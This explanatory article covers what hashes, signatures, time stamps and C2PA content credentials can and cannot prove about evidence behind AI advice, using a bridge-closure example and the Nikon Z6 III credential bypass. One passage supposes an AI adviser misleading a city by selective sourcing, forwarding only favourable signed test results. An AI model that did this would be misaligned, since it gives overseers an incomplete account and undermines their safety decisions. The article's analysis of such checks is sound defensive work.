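# What provenance and chain-of-custody records can prove about the evidence behind AI advice

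## What is a provenance record, and why would anyone want one for an AI's advice?

A provenance record is an account of where an item came from and what people or machines did to it. Museums keep them for paintings and hospitals for blood samples. For a digital file, the record usually consists of fingerprints and signatures computed from the file itself, which let someone who never met the photographer or visited the laboratory check part of the history. Chain of custody, a related term from police work, means an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. Both ideas now matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems back their advice with evidence such as photographs, datasets, documents, and logs of their own work. The recipient, meaning the person or organization that gets the advice, has to decide whether to rely on it.

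Suppose a city uses an AI adviser to monitor its bridges, and one morning the adviser recommends closing a road bridge. It supplies a photograph of a crack in a girder, strain readings (how far the steel stretches under load), results from an ultrasonic test (which uses sound to look for flaws inside the metal), an inspector's report, and a log of its search through the city's files. The city engineer has perhaps an hour to decide. Closing the bridge unnecessarily would send ambulances on a longer route for weeks, but wrongly keeping it open could kill people.

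Something similar has already happened, though without an AI adviser. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England on 3 December 2025, a fake picture spread on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, heard of it at about half past midnight, according to Luck's *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*. It stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. He said it checks such reports against drivers' accounts, CCTV and structural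 monitoring, and that AI and public reports "do not replace evidence".

That was probably the right decision, since a ninety-minute delay is minor compared with a train on a broken bridge. But it is easy to be suspicious of one anonymous picture. The same picture is much harder to dismiss when it comes with strain readings and an inspector's report, and there is more to check.

### Why not just check the answer?

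Some answers need no supporting evidence. If a program gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can check by multiplying them. Finding the factors may have been hard, but multiplying them takes a minute, and the check is valid whether or not the program was well written.

Computer scientists have generalised this. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues survey programs that return each answer with a "witness", a short, easily checked proof that the answer is right. One example in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) is the greatest common divisor. If a user asks such a program for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, it returns 18, plus the numbers 4 and −5. The user checks that 18 divides both, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so it can't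 be bigger than 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program found 4 and −5. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred such algorithms, and they argue that only algorithms of this kind are satisfactory for complicated tasks.

The advice "close the bridge" has no witness, partly because nobody can write down exactly what would make it correct. That depends on how likely the steel is to fail this winter, what the detour costs, and how much risk the council will accept.

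A less obvious reason, which matters more here, is that in the bridge example the adviser supplies both the description of the problem and the solution. The user in the divisor example typed in 252 and 198, but the input in the bridge example is the condition of the bridge, which the city doesn't have on file. Even if every calculation from the strain readings to the recommendation came with a perfect witness, the city would only know that the recommendation follows from *those readings*.

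So the recipient has to check the evidence instead. Often the best way is to send somebody out with a torch and an ultrasonic probe. This takes time, and for some items it is impossible, because nobody can go back and measure last March's strain. Provenance records let the engineer do some of the checking from a desk. They are also useful later if an inquiry wants to know what evidence the city had when it decided.

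### Hashes, signatures, certificates and time stamps

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, requires a hash function to make it infeasible to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different files with the same hash.

A hash alone protects very little, because whoever alters a file can compute the new hash and send both. A digital signature adds something the forger can't compute. The signer holds a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. Only the secret key can produce the signature for a given file, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

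A toy version is small enough to work by hand. A sensor records four strain readings: 212, 215, 213 and 214. To compute the hash, it multiplies the first reading by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, then adds the results to get 2,137. The hash is the remainder after dividing that sum by 33, which is 25. The sensor's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the hash, the sensor raises 25 to the 7th power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The result, 31, is the signature sent with the readings.

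The city receives the readings and the number 31. It computes the hash itself and gets 25. Then it cubes 31 to get 29,791 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 25. The two numbers match, so the check passes.

Now somebody changes the last reading from 214 to 314 to make the girder look overstressed. The sum becomes 2,537 and the hash becomes 29. The signature still yields 25, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger would need the signature for 29, and computing that requires the secret 7.

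This is RSA, one of the three signature techniques that NIST's standard approves, but with numbers far too small to be secure. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the secret key. The real standard replaces 33 with a number of at least 2,048 bits (about 617 decimal digits), and nobody knows a practical way to factor a properly chosen number of that size. The toy hash is also weak, because a forger could add 33 to the first reading and the hash would stay at 25. Real hash functions scatter their outputs. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1993) says that any change to the message "will, with very high probability" produce a different hash.

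NIST warns that a failed check shows only that this signature does not verify for this data under this key, not whether the data are correct. The check will fail if a forger alters the readings, but also if a clerk opens them in a spreadsheet and saves them with an extra decimal place.

A passed check tells the city that the holder of some key signed the readings, but not who that holder is. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a working pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A certificate is meant to identify the key's owner. It is a small file that binds a public key to a named owner, and a certification authority signs it after seeing proof of the owner's identity. The authority should also check that the applicant holds the matching secret key. Otherwise a crook could register the sensor's public key under his own name and claim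 the sensor's readings as his.

A signer can write any date into a file, and a sensor's clock can drift or be set back. A trusted time stamp takes the time from an outside service instead. The signer sends the service the file's hash, and the service adds the current time, signs the two together and sends the result back, without seeing the file. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published the idea in 1991, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. The stamp shows only that the file existed by the stamped time, so a photograph from 2019 can get a valid stamp today. But if a thief steals the laboratory's key in June, a signature stamped in May can still be trusted.

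### From evidence bags to files

Long before computers, police and courts had to establish whether a piece of evidence was the same item that had been collected. Suppose the city drills a small disc of steel out of the cracked girder. The technician seals it in a numbered bag and signs a form. The courier signs when collecting the bag, the laboratory's clerk when receiving it, and the metallurgist when breaking the seal. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes the traditional record as showing who accessed the evidence, when, and for what purpose, from collection to courtroom.

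The form works because there is only one disc, which can't be in the laboratory's cupboard and the contractor's van at the same time. If the form leaves an hour unexplained, somebody could have swapped the disc during that hour.

Unlike physical evidence, a file can be copied exactly, held by twenty people at once, and edited without leaving a physical mark. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) note in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, a guide for people who run evidence stores, that the content usually matters, not the disk it is stored on. Once a laboratory has copied a seized drive, there are at least two copies of the evidence. Ordinary check-in and check-out still works for the drive, but a hash does the job of the sealed bag for the data. Somebody computes and records the hash at collection, and any later copy with the same hash is as good as the first.

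In one way a hash is better than the sealed bag, because it hardly matters who held the file in between. But it can only detect changes made after it was computed. The technician who sealed the bag had stood on the bridge and knew what went into it, whereas a hash that the laboratory computes on Tuesday can't show what happened to the file on Monday.

It also matters who keeps the list of hashes. Vela and Pellicer rank digital custody schemes by how much they guarantee:

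- The weakest is a plain list of who opened the file.
- A hash chain is stronger. Each entry's fingerprint takes in the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry spoils every later one. The administrator of the list can still alter an entry and recompute everything after it.
- Signatures make it possible to hold someone responsible. A hash chain can reveal that a reading changed without any clue as to who changed it.
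- A ledger shared among several parties removes the need to trust a single keeper. The reviews that Vela and Pellicer cite found that many such schemes never got out of the laboratory.

Adding signatures is probably the step that matters most for the city, because an engineer who finds an altered strain reading will want to know whom to call.

### Seven questions about any item

With the photograph or the readings on the screen, the engineer can ask the following.

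1. *Is it unchanged?* A valid signature answers this, back to the moment of signing and no further.
2. *Who signed it?* The signature identifies a key and the certificate attaches a name to the key. The name is wrong if somebody stole the key or the certification authority was careless.
3. *When?* A trusted time stamp gives a latest possible date, provided the stamping service is honest and its clock is right.
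4. *What steps produced it?* Here cryptography only protects people's statements about the steps. An attestation is a signed statement that somebody carried out a named step on named inputs and got named outputs. If the laboratory attests that it filtered the ultrasonic data with a certain program, the city knows that the laboratory made that statement and can't easily disown it.
5. *Is anything missing?* Sometimes a gap is visible. If the sensor numbers its readings, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 stands out. A second sensor that the adviser never mentioned leaves no gap anywhere.
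6. *Does it support the claim?* This is a matter for engineers. The photograph may be authentic and the crack may be in the paint.
7. *Is it true?* No signature can settle this. A sensor that a contractor glued to the wrong girder will sign the wrong readings, and every signature will verify.

People often confuse these claims, partly because "verified", "authentic" and "valid" all sound like "true". Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, make keeping such claims apart the first principle of their review of evidence about images and video. They discuss signed manifests, the records of origin and edits that the C2PA standard attaches to media files. They point out that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture happened, and that a valid signed history can omit the very event in dispute. Both points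 apply equally to strain readings.

Even where cryptography does answer, the answer rests on assumptions, and Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, puts them in an exact form. The paper designs signed records for AI systems in fields such as clinical trials (Kao's company has patent applications on some of the details). Each record holds a fixed number *k* of hashes and carries one signature. Kao proves that an attacker who tries to pass off a record of an event that the signing routine never processed succeeds with a chance of at most

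*k* × (chance of finding two inputs with the same hash) + (chance of forging a signature).

Typically *k* is 12 or less, and with sound algorithms both chances are negligible. That is about as strong as a guarantee gets.

But Kao then interprets the result to mean that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions", which claims too much. In the proof, the attacker may ask the signing routine to sign any event, real or invented, and only events that the routine never signed count as forgeries. So if the laboratory invents an ultrasonic test and signs the record, the record is valid and the theorem still holds. Kao also counts the suppression of records among the attacker's powers, but none of the three properties the paper proves covers an event that nobody records.

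The proof also gives little assurance once a secret key leaks, and Kao does not cover key management, where much of the practical risk lies. NIST says the security of the whole system depends on signers keeping their keys secret, and that following the standard does not by itself make a product secure. NIST also does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and it approved replacements in August 2024. This longer-term risk matters because a city may need its bridge files to hold up for fifty years.

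### Who might be deceiving the city?

How much any of this helps depends on who is being dishonest.

The source itself might be unreliable. The inspector may have written the report from his van without inspecting anything. His signature doesn't make the report true, but it gives him some reason to do the inspection, because he can't plausibly say that somebody else wrote the report if it turns out to be invented.

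Someone might interfere with the ultrasonic results in transit, either between the laboratory and the adviser or between the adviser and the city. Signatures were designed for this and handle it well. An outsider without the laboratory's key can block or delay the results, but can't alter them without invalidating the signature.

The operator, meaning the company or department that runs the adviser, is a harder case. If it administers the logs and holds the signing keys, it can delete an awkward entry, rebuild the chain and sign the new version, and every check will still pass. Vela and Pellicer touch on this problem when they describe custody systems whose guardian must also prove the systems' integrity to outsiders.

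The AI itself might mislead the city, even without ill intent, since a poor search can mislead as badly as a dishonest one. If the adviser only passes on files that the sensor and the laboratory have already signed, it can't alter them unnoticed. But advisers tend to do more than that. This one crops the photograph and turns the raw readings into a chart. The sensor's signature covers the original file and won't verify for the chart, so the adviser signs the chart with its own key. The city now holds a valid signature, but it comes from the party whose advice the city is trying to check. The city can ask for the original file as well, or fetch it straight from the sensor.

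Fetching originals does not stop an adviser from choosing which ones to send. Suppose the laboratory ran forty ultrasonic tests along the girder and three of them found a flaw. The adviser forwards only those three, unaltered and signed by the laboratory. This is selective sourcing, which means choosing genuine items that favour a conclusion, and an engineer who checks all three signatures will find nothing wrong.

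## What does a valid content credential on a photo or document prove?

A valid content credential on the crack photograph proves that the photograph matches its attached record and that the holder of a particular key signed that record. Anything else in the record, such as where the inspector stood or which edits somebody made, is a claim that the credential does not prove. How much the engineer should trust that claim depends on who made it and how well the signing equipment protected its key.

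The rules come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group formed in 2021. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI, according to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. The group published version 2.3 of its technical standard, *Content Credentials* (2026), in January 2026. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 followed in April and October.

### From the shutter to the signature

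The inspector photographs the girder. Software in the camera saves the picture as a JPEG and writes a set of assertions, which is C2PA's word for individual statements about a file. They list the actions taken so far, which is only "created", and might also give the camera's model and position or include a thumbnail. One assertion, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the photograph that ties the record to this exact file. According to C2PA (2025), only the list of actions and the hard binding are compulsory.

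The camera then writes a claim, a short document that lists each assertion and its hash, and signs the claim with its secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera stores inside the JPEG.

Each of these layers blocks a different forgery, as an example with the toy key that signed the strain readings can show. Suppose the photograph's hash is 25. The camera writes 25 into the hard-binding assertion, which hashes to 11. The claim contains the 11 and hashes to 8. The camera signs the 8, which with this key gives a signature of 2. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 2 to get 8.

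Suppose a contractor who wants the bridge open retouches the photograph to remove the crack, which changes its hash to 19. The city's tool computes 19, finds 25 in the assertion and reports a mismatch. If he changes the assertion to 19, the assertion's own hash changes, say to 30, and no longer matches the 11 in the claim. If he corrects the claim too, its hash becomes 14, but the signature still yields 8. He can't compute a signature for 14 without the camera's secret key. But he can sign everything again with his own key, and then the city is protected only if it checks the signer against a list that doesn't include him.

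The C2PA standard lets a hard binding cover only part of a file, although C2PA's 2025 explainer says that any change to the file will invalidate the manifest. Since version 2.2 of the standard, signers have been able to leave out the sections where photo software traditionally keeps captions and dates. Somebody may therefore be able to rewrite an ordinary caption without breaking the credential, so a caption inside the manifest is safer to rely on.

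The camera should also get a trusted time stamp, but on a bridge it may have no connection to the stamping service. According to C2PA, a manifest without a time stamp becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. Suppose the inspector took the picture on 3 March and the certificate runs until 31 December. If a computer at the office gets a stamp on 10 April, the city can show for decades that the photograph existed by that date. If nobody gets one before the new year, the check will fail in January even though the photograph has not changed. In its camera example, C2PA writes that the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", which is true only if somebody adds the stamp.

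Camera Bits, which makes the press photographers' program Photo Mechanic, says that time stamps are missing from most cameras that sign with C2PA, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). Camera Bits has a commercial interest in this claim because it is developing a tool for managing credentials. But Canon seems to have seen the same need. In May 2026, it launched a system that applies certificates and trusted time stamps to the manifest information from its cameras, according to Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*.

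### Statements by the camera and statements by people

The camera records its lens and model, and the inspector types the caption "girder 7, north face". A C2PA manifest can contain both machine-made and human-made assertions, and the signature protects them equally well from later changes. The camera's software can read the lens model directly, but it can't detect which girder is in front of it. If the inspector was at girder 9, the credential will preserve the incorrect caption.

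Machine-made assertions can also be wrong, for example if the camera's clock is set to the wrong time zone, but they are harder to get wrong through carelessness or wishful thinking.

Since version 2.0, in January 2024, a claim has listed "created" assertions, which the signer makes, separately from "gathered" ones, which the signing software collects. This helps the engineer see whether the signer stands behind a statement. It doesn't show whether a person typed the statement, so the engineer still has to read the assertions one by one.

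The inspector usually doesn't sign the credential. C2PA's trust list covers certificates for hardware and software, and CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), from a working group on claims by creators, explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose product made the claim. A photographer who wants a verifiable name on a picture has to add a separate identity assertion, which proves control of a digital identity. Without one, a valid credential can tie the crack photograph to a make of camera, but the photographer's name is only typed text that the credential doesn't verify.

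### What happens when the adviser crops the picture

The adviser crops the photograph so that the crack fills the frame. The new file no longer matches the camera's hard binding, so editing software that follows the standard writes a new manifest for the crop, with its own hash and signature, and cites the original as an ingredient. When it adds the ingredient, the software validates the original's credential and records the result. C2PA distinguishes parent ingredients (the picture that somebody edited), components (a clip inside a longer video) and inputs (such as the prompt for an image generator).

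The cropped file normally still contains the camera's manifest, but the city can check less of it than before. C2PA defines the latest, or "active", manifest as the one whose bindings to the content a tool can validate. The city can still verify the camera's signature on the old claim, but it can't recompute the hash of the uncropped photograph because it doesn't have that photograph. It now has to rely on the editing software's record that the crop came from that photograph, and the adviser runs that software.

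The list of edits may also be incomplete. C2PA acknowledges that "provenance is not always complete", because somebody can edit a file with software that doesn't update the record. In version 2.3 of its specification, it recommends that every list of actions include a declaration of whether the list is complete, but no checking tool can confirm that declaration.

Software that handles the file later may also redact certain earlier assertions, for instance to hide a photographer's location. It can't rewrite them, and the new claim has to declare the redaction, so the engineer will at least know that something was removed.

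A manifest can refer to assertion data on a server instead of storing it in the file, and a checking tool doesn't fetch or validate that data unless an application specifically needs it. Version 2.3 added references without a hash, which C2PA (2026) presents as a way to point to trusted sources in the cloud. Whoever runs the server can change data referenced this way after the signing, and the credential will still be valid. The reference therefore doesn't prove to the engineer what the data was when the credential was signed.

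### What the city's checking tool tests

The tool goes through the following checks, in roughly this order.

| Check | What the tool does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Active manifest | Looks for the latest manifest in the file, or in a store outside it | Nobody made a credential, or something stripped it out |
| Claim | Reads the claim and looks for its required parts | The file has suffered damage, or faulty software wrote it |
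| Signature | Tests the signature against the claim, then traces the signer's certificate to an issuer on a trust list | If the signature doesn't fit, the claim changed after signing. If the issuer isn't listed, the claim may be intact but the signer is a stranger |
| Time stamp | Tests whether an accepted service stamped the record while the certificate was valid | The date is only the signer's statement, and the manifest fails once the certificate expires |
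| Revocation | Looks for a notice that the issuer has withdrawn the certificate | The issuer no longer stands behind the key, perhaps because of a theft or a flaw in the device |
| Assertions | Recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim | Someone altered or damaged a statement, such as the location, after the signing |
| Ingredients | Checks the cited earlier versions and their recorded results | The history has a break, although the latest version may be intact |
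| Content | Recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the hard binding | The picture changed after the signing |

Only the last check examines the picture itself, and it fails even if a website has just shrunk the picture to fit a phone.

Two tools can also give different results for the same file. C2PA lets a tool built for an older version of its standard skip the parts of a manifest it doesn't support and process the rest. It asks developers to tell users when this happens, who could otherwise mistake a partial check for a full one.

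### Valid, trusted and true

C2PA grades a manifest as well-formed if it has the right structure, valid if it also passes the cryptographic checks, and trusted if, in addition, the signer's certificate traces back to a trust list. The manifest on the contractor's re-signed photograph could be valid, but it shouldn't be graded as trusted unless he has a certificate from a listed issuer.

The main list is C2PA's own. A certification authority can join if it meets C2PA's certificate policy, and anyone who runs a checking tool can add other lists. C2PA launched a conformance programme in 2025 to support its list. A manufacturer signs a legal agreement, submits evidence that its product follows the standard and the security requirements, and then appears on a public register. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, argues that this gives confidence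 through "verifiable behavior". That fairly describes the programme's aim, although the Initiative exists to promote the technology.

By mid-2026 some phone cameras had passed the programme, but no dedicated camera had. If the inspector used a dedicated camera, the city's tool might find an intact manifest but still report the signer as untrusted. The engineer would then have to decide whether to accept the manufacturer's own list, which may be reasonable for a large manufacturer.

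The programme's security levels are supposed to show how hard it would be to misuse a particular product, which a place on the trust list doesn't show. Before issuing a certificate, the authority examines the product's design and current state of security, and records the resulting level in the certificate. The requirements cover the key, the environment in which the software makes the credential, and the data on their way to that environment. Microsoft's researchers attribute the levels to version 2.3, though C2PA had already described them in September 2025.

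A level describes a product as it was on the day the authority issued the certificate. If someone finds a flaw two months later, the certificate still shows the same level until the issuer revokes it, as Nikon did in 2025 after a user obtained a valid signature on a doctored picture.

Even the highest grade does not prove what condition the girder is in. C2PA writes that credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether the recorded history is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), says that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true".

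### Why an offline camera is a weak place to sign

Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline device, such as a camera, adds the provenance. This conclusion comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, rather than from a competitor.

The person who might cheat has physical possession of the camera and can take it apart, study its software for months, and look for a way to extract the signing key or feed a prepared picture into the signing routine. If he succeeds, his signatures will pass verification. An offline camera also can't check whether its certificate is still valid, and the manufacturer can't repair the camera remotely.

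A cloud service keeps its signing key in a guarded data centre that its users never enter. The operator can watch for strange requests and fix a flaw for everyone at once. This works very well for pictures from an AI image generator, because the same operator makes the picture and signs it. It works less well for photographs, because the service can sign the pixels it receives but can't tell whether they came from a camera.

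So a photograph needs protection inside the device. A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a chip that holds the key and runs only approved code, so someone who controls the rest of the device still can't read the key. Young and colleagues call enclaves essential for trustworthy photographs and recordings. An enclave alone won't be enough if the owner can tamper with the pixels before they reach it.

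Apple tackles that weakness in Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple then develops and signs the picture in its secured cloud, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Developers who discussed the design objected that a user could still photograph a screen, and that its guarantee of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Sony claims on its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page that it can verify that one of its cameras captured a real three-dimensional subject and not a flat picture on a screen. The service covers only still images, and it might have trouble with a flat subject, such as a steel plate with a hairline crack.

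An ordinary camera's credential is still useful because it stops the contractor from retouching the picture on its way to the city, unless he can break into a camera. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show validated credentials from offline devices, and that developers look for ways to discourage overreliance on them when the security level is low.

### When the credential goes missing

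The photograph may have no credential by the time it reaches the city. Fastly, which delivers web content, explains in *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* that its image service strips embedded metadata by default to keep files small. Customers can choose to keep the C2PA data, and Fastly then re-signs the file with a record of its own changes. If a service resizes a picture but leaves the old manifest in place, the content check fails.

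In February 2026 C2PA reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials. The figure doesn't measure how many credentials survive being shared through a social network or messaging app, which the engineer would want to know.

A missing credential is therefore not evidence of a fake. Young and colleagues worry that people will dismiss real pictures because they lack credentials, and that attackers will exploit the confusion to make real pictures look synthetic.

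C2PA offers a way to recover a lost credential. Before anyone publishes the photograph, software embeds an identifying number in the pixels as an invisible watermark and saves a copy of the manifest in a searchable store. If a website later strips the manifest from the file, the city's tool can read the number, fetch the copy from the store and check the signature. C2PA calls a credential with this backup "durable".

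But if the website has also recompressed the picture, its hash won't match the one in the recovered manifest. The city then knows the recorded history of a picture with this watermark, but not that every pixel is still as the camera saved it. Comparing the picture with the thumbnail in the manifest would reveal a crude alteration, though perhaps not the removal of a thin crack.

A fingerprint, in C2PA's sense, can also lead back to the manifest. Software computes it from the picture's content, and unlike an ordinary hash, it stays much the same when the picture changes only a little. A shrunken copy can therefore still lead to the original's record, without anything hidden in the pixels. However, different pictures can have matching fingerprints, which might happen when an inspector photographs forty nearly identical girders.

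Young and colleagues use these differences to decide which results deserve what they call high confidence, meaning that a tool can validate, under defined conditions, what the record states about a picture's origin and edits. They accept two routes:

- The tool validates a C2PA manifest that is attached to the file.
- The tool reads a watermark that leads to a valid C2PA manifest.

The recovery route offers high confidence only when software made and signed the manifest in a highly secure environment, which again rules out the ordinary offline camera. A fingerprint match doesn't qualify, and fingerprinting is also expensive at scale, but the researchers recommend it for investigators who can examine a picture by hand. For public tools, they suggest showing only high-confidence results and clearly marking any weaker ones that are shown. This seems sensible for a tool that millions of people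 glance at, but the engineer is closer to an investigator and would probably want to see the weaker results too.

Watermarks also have weaknesses. If anyone can use the detector, an attacker can keep making slight changes to the picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues want additional safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before companies open their detectors to the public. They also report a lack of robust watermarking techniques for pure black-and-white images, which could include the city's scanned drawings of the bridge and many of its old reports.

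### Reports and plain text

C2PA's standard also covers PDFs and, since version 1.4 in November 2023, the file formats of common office programs. The inspector's PDF can therefore have a credential much like the photograph's, and the pictures inside it can have their own. But a valid credential doesn't show that the inspector wrote the report, because the signer may be the program that saved the file.

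Plain text is harder to handle because it has no built-in place to store a manifest. C2PA guidance from May 2025 still listed text among the formats that can't hold one, and suggested storing the manifest externally. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added a way to embed the manifest in the text itself, using Unicode's variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally choose between forms of a symbol. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode an entire manifest in characters that readers don't see.

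These characters are easy to lose. Someone who copies a paragraph from a signed page into an email may leave the manifest behind, or bring it along with text that it no longer matches. Retyping the paragraph always loses it. Watermarks don't help much, since Young and colleagues note that every text watermarking method is vulnerable to attacks such as paraphrasing, and that detection gets worse on short passages.

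Paraphrasing is a large part of an adviser's job. The adviser reduces an eleven-page report to "the inspector found a structural crack in girder 7". The credential on the inspector's PDF doesn't cover that new sentence. The engineer needs the PDF with its credential intact, and then has to read what the inspector wrote about girder 7.

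## How can a valid credential sit on misleading media?

A picture with a valid credential can mislead the city even if the cryptography works. The camera may sign an image it never captured, or photograph a staged scene. Someone may steal a signing key. A website may summarise an accurate record in a misleading way, or a genuine picture may carry a false caption. These problems need different remedies, and none fully solves its problem.

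### The camera signs a picture it never took

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new built-in software for its Z6 III camera, making it the first Nikon product to support content credentials. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had bypassed it.

Horshack had two Z6 IIIs and had switched on credentials in only one of them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes what he did:

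1. With the ordinary camera, he photographed a graphic he had made in Photoshop, which read "Hacked by Horshack!"
2. He moved the memory card to the credentialed camera and chose Multiple Exposure, a mode that blends several shots into one picture.
3. He selected the photograph on the card as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on, which gave a black frame.
4. The camera blended the two and signed the result.

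The black frame added nothing to the image, so the signed picture showed only the graphic. That picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool. Horshack did this without accessing the secret key. The camera had treated a file from the memory card as if its own sensor had captured it.

Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw file format with an encoder he had written, and inserted it into a file from the ordinary camera. The credentialed camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image.

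PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could go on signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud. Later in September Nikon told owners that it was revoking every certificate it had issued since the launch. This also invalidated the credentials on genuine pictures, which Nikon said "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

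Even then, checking tools kept accepting the pug picture. The standard software included a check for revoked certificates, but the available tools didn't run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should have.

The problem persisted into 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, reports that Adobe's Inspect tool labeled a picture from Horshack's camera valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, labeled it invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, which the researchers date to November 2025, although Nikon's email went out in September.

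The reason is partly privacy. C2PA's standard makes revocation checks optional and only allows tools to check a certificate's status by asking online, which can reveal that somebody is examining a picture signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer that tools download a list of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the standard forbids such lists.

Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists changes to remote shooting, autofocus and exposure in the camera's next software version, 2.01, but none to credentials. It is unclear whether the service is running again.

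This vulnerability is easy to fix. The camera could reject unsigned pictures in Multiple Exposure mode, as PetaPixel suggested, or never sign multiple exposures, as Horshack suggested. Confirming that no other feature lets a stored file reach the signing routine is harder.

### The camera photographs a screen or a staged scene

Horshack's first signed picture was originally a photograph of a graphic. If he had pointed the credentialed camera at the graphic, he would have got a valid signature without finding a flaw. The credential would also have been accurate, since the camera did photograph the graphic.

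The usual remedy is to record depth. If a camera faces a screen 40 centimetres away, every part of the picture is about that far from the lens, whereas the edge of a real girder might be 210 centimetres away and the steel behind it 225. Sony first offered its check for a three-dimensional subject to newsrooms and now offers it to individual photographers as part of a service called Camera Verify, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

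A depth check can't detect a staged scene, because a staged scene has real depth. Someone who wants the bridge closed could scratch a line into the paint and rub dirt into it. The camera would then correctly record a three-dimensional girder with what looks like a crack. The ultrasonic test is a much better check of whether the crack is real than anything in the photograph's manifest.

### Someone steals a key, or the signer lies

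In a forgery that Young and colleagues describe, an attacker generates a picture with AI, strips out its manifest and watermark, and takes a screenshot of it. He then signs the screenshot with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that a camera captured it. If someone has reported the theft and the checking tool has an up-to-date trust list, the tool can warn the public. Young and colleagues accept that otherwise even a tool that shows only high-confidence results may display the false history.

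Revocation only helps after somebody has noticed the theft. This might be good enough for a newspaper's archive, where an editor can withdraw a picture later, but it is not much help to an engineer who has an hour to decide about a bridge.

A dishonest signer with a genuine certificate is harder to deal with, because there is no theft to report. C2PA's conformance programme is supposed to keep unreliable products off the trust list. Young and colleagues call it a transparent, industry-wide assurance process. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine a product's functions or source code. A public register helps people find out who is responsible for a bad signature, but if Golaszewski and colleagues are right, the engineer shouldn't assume that anyone independent has tested the product.

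### An accurate record makes a real picture look fake

Suppose the contractor who wants the bridge open can't remove the crack from the inspector's photograph without leaving a record of the edit. He could instead make the real crack look fake. He opens the genuine photograph in an AI editor and erases a bird dropping in the corner. The editor accurately records that an AI tool changed part of the picture, adds its watermark and signs the record. A website that reads only the watermark then labels the photograph as AI-generated or modified, and the contractor tells the council that the crack is fake.

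Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, meaning a trick that makes authentic media appear synthetic or vice versa. In the bird-dropping version, every statement in the manifest is true, but the one-line summary is misleading.

They propose that checking tools show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited region. The engineer could then see that the bird dropping is gone and the crack hasn't changed. They also want social networks to let users download the full manifest, because a feed has little room for such details.

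Someone still has to decide whether an edit matters, and its size is a poor guide. A hairline crack may take up less than one per cent of a photograph, so adding or removing the crack could look trivial on a map of changes.

Their advice to show the public only high-confidence results would help here too. For media that a secure cloud service has signed, watermarked and fingerprinted, Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justify high confidence. A watermark that doesn't lead to a matching manifest isn't among the 20, so a tool that followed this rule wouldn't display the misleading label.

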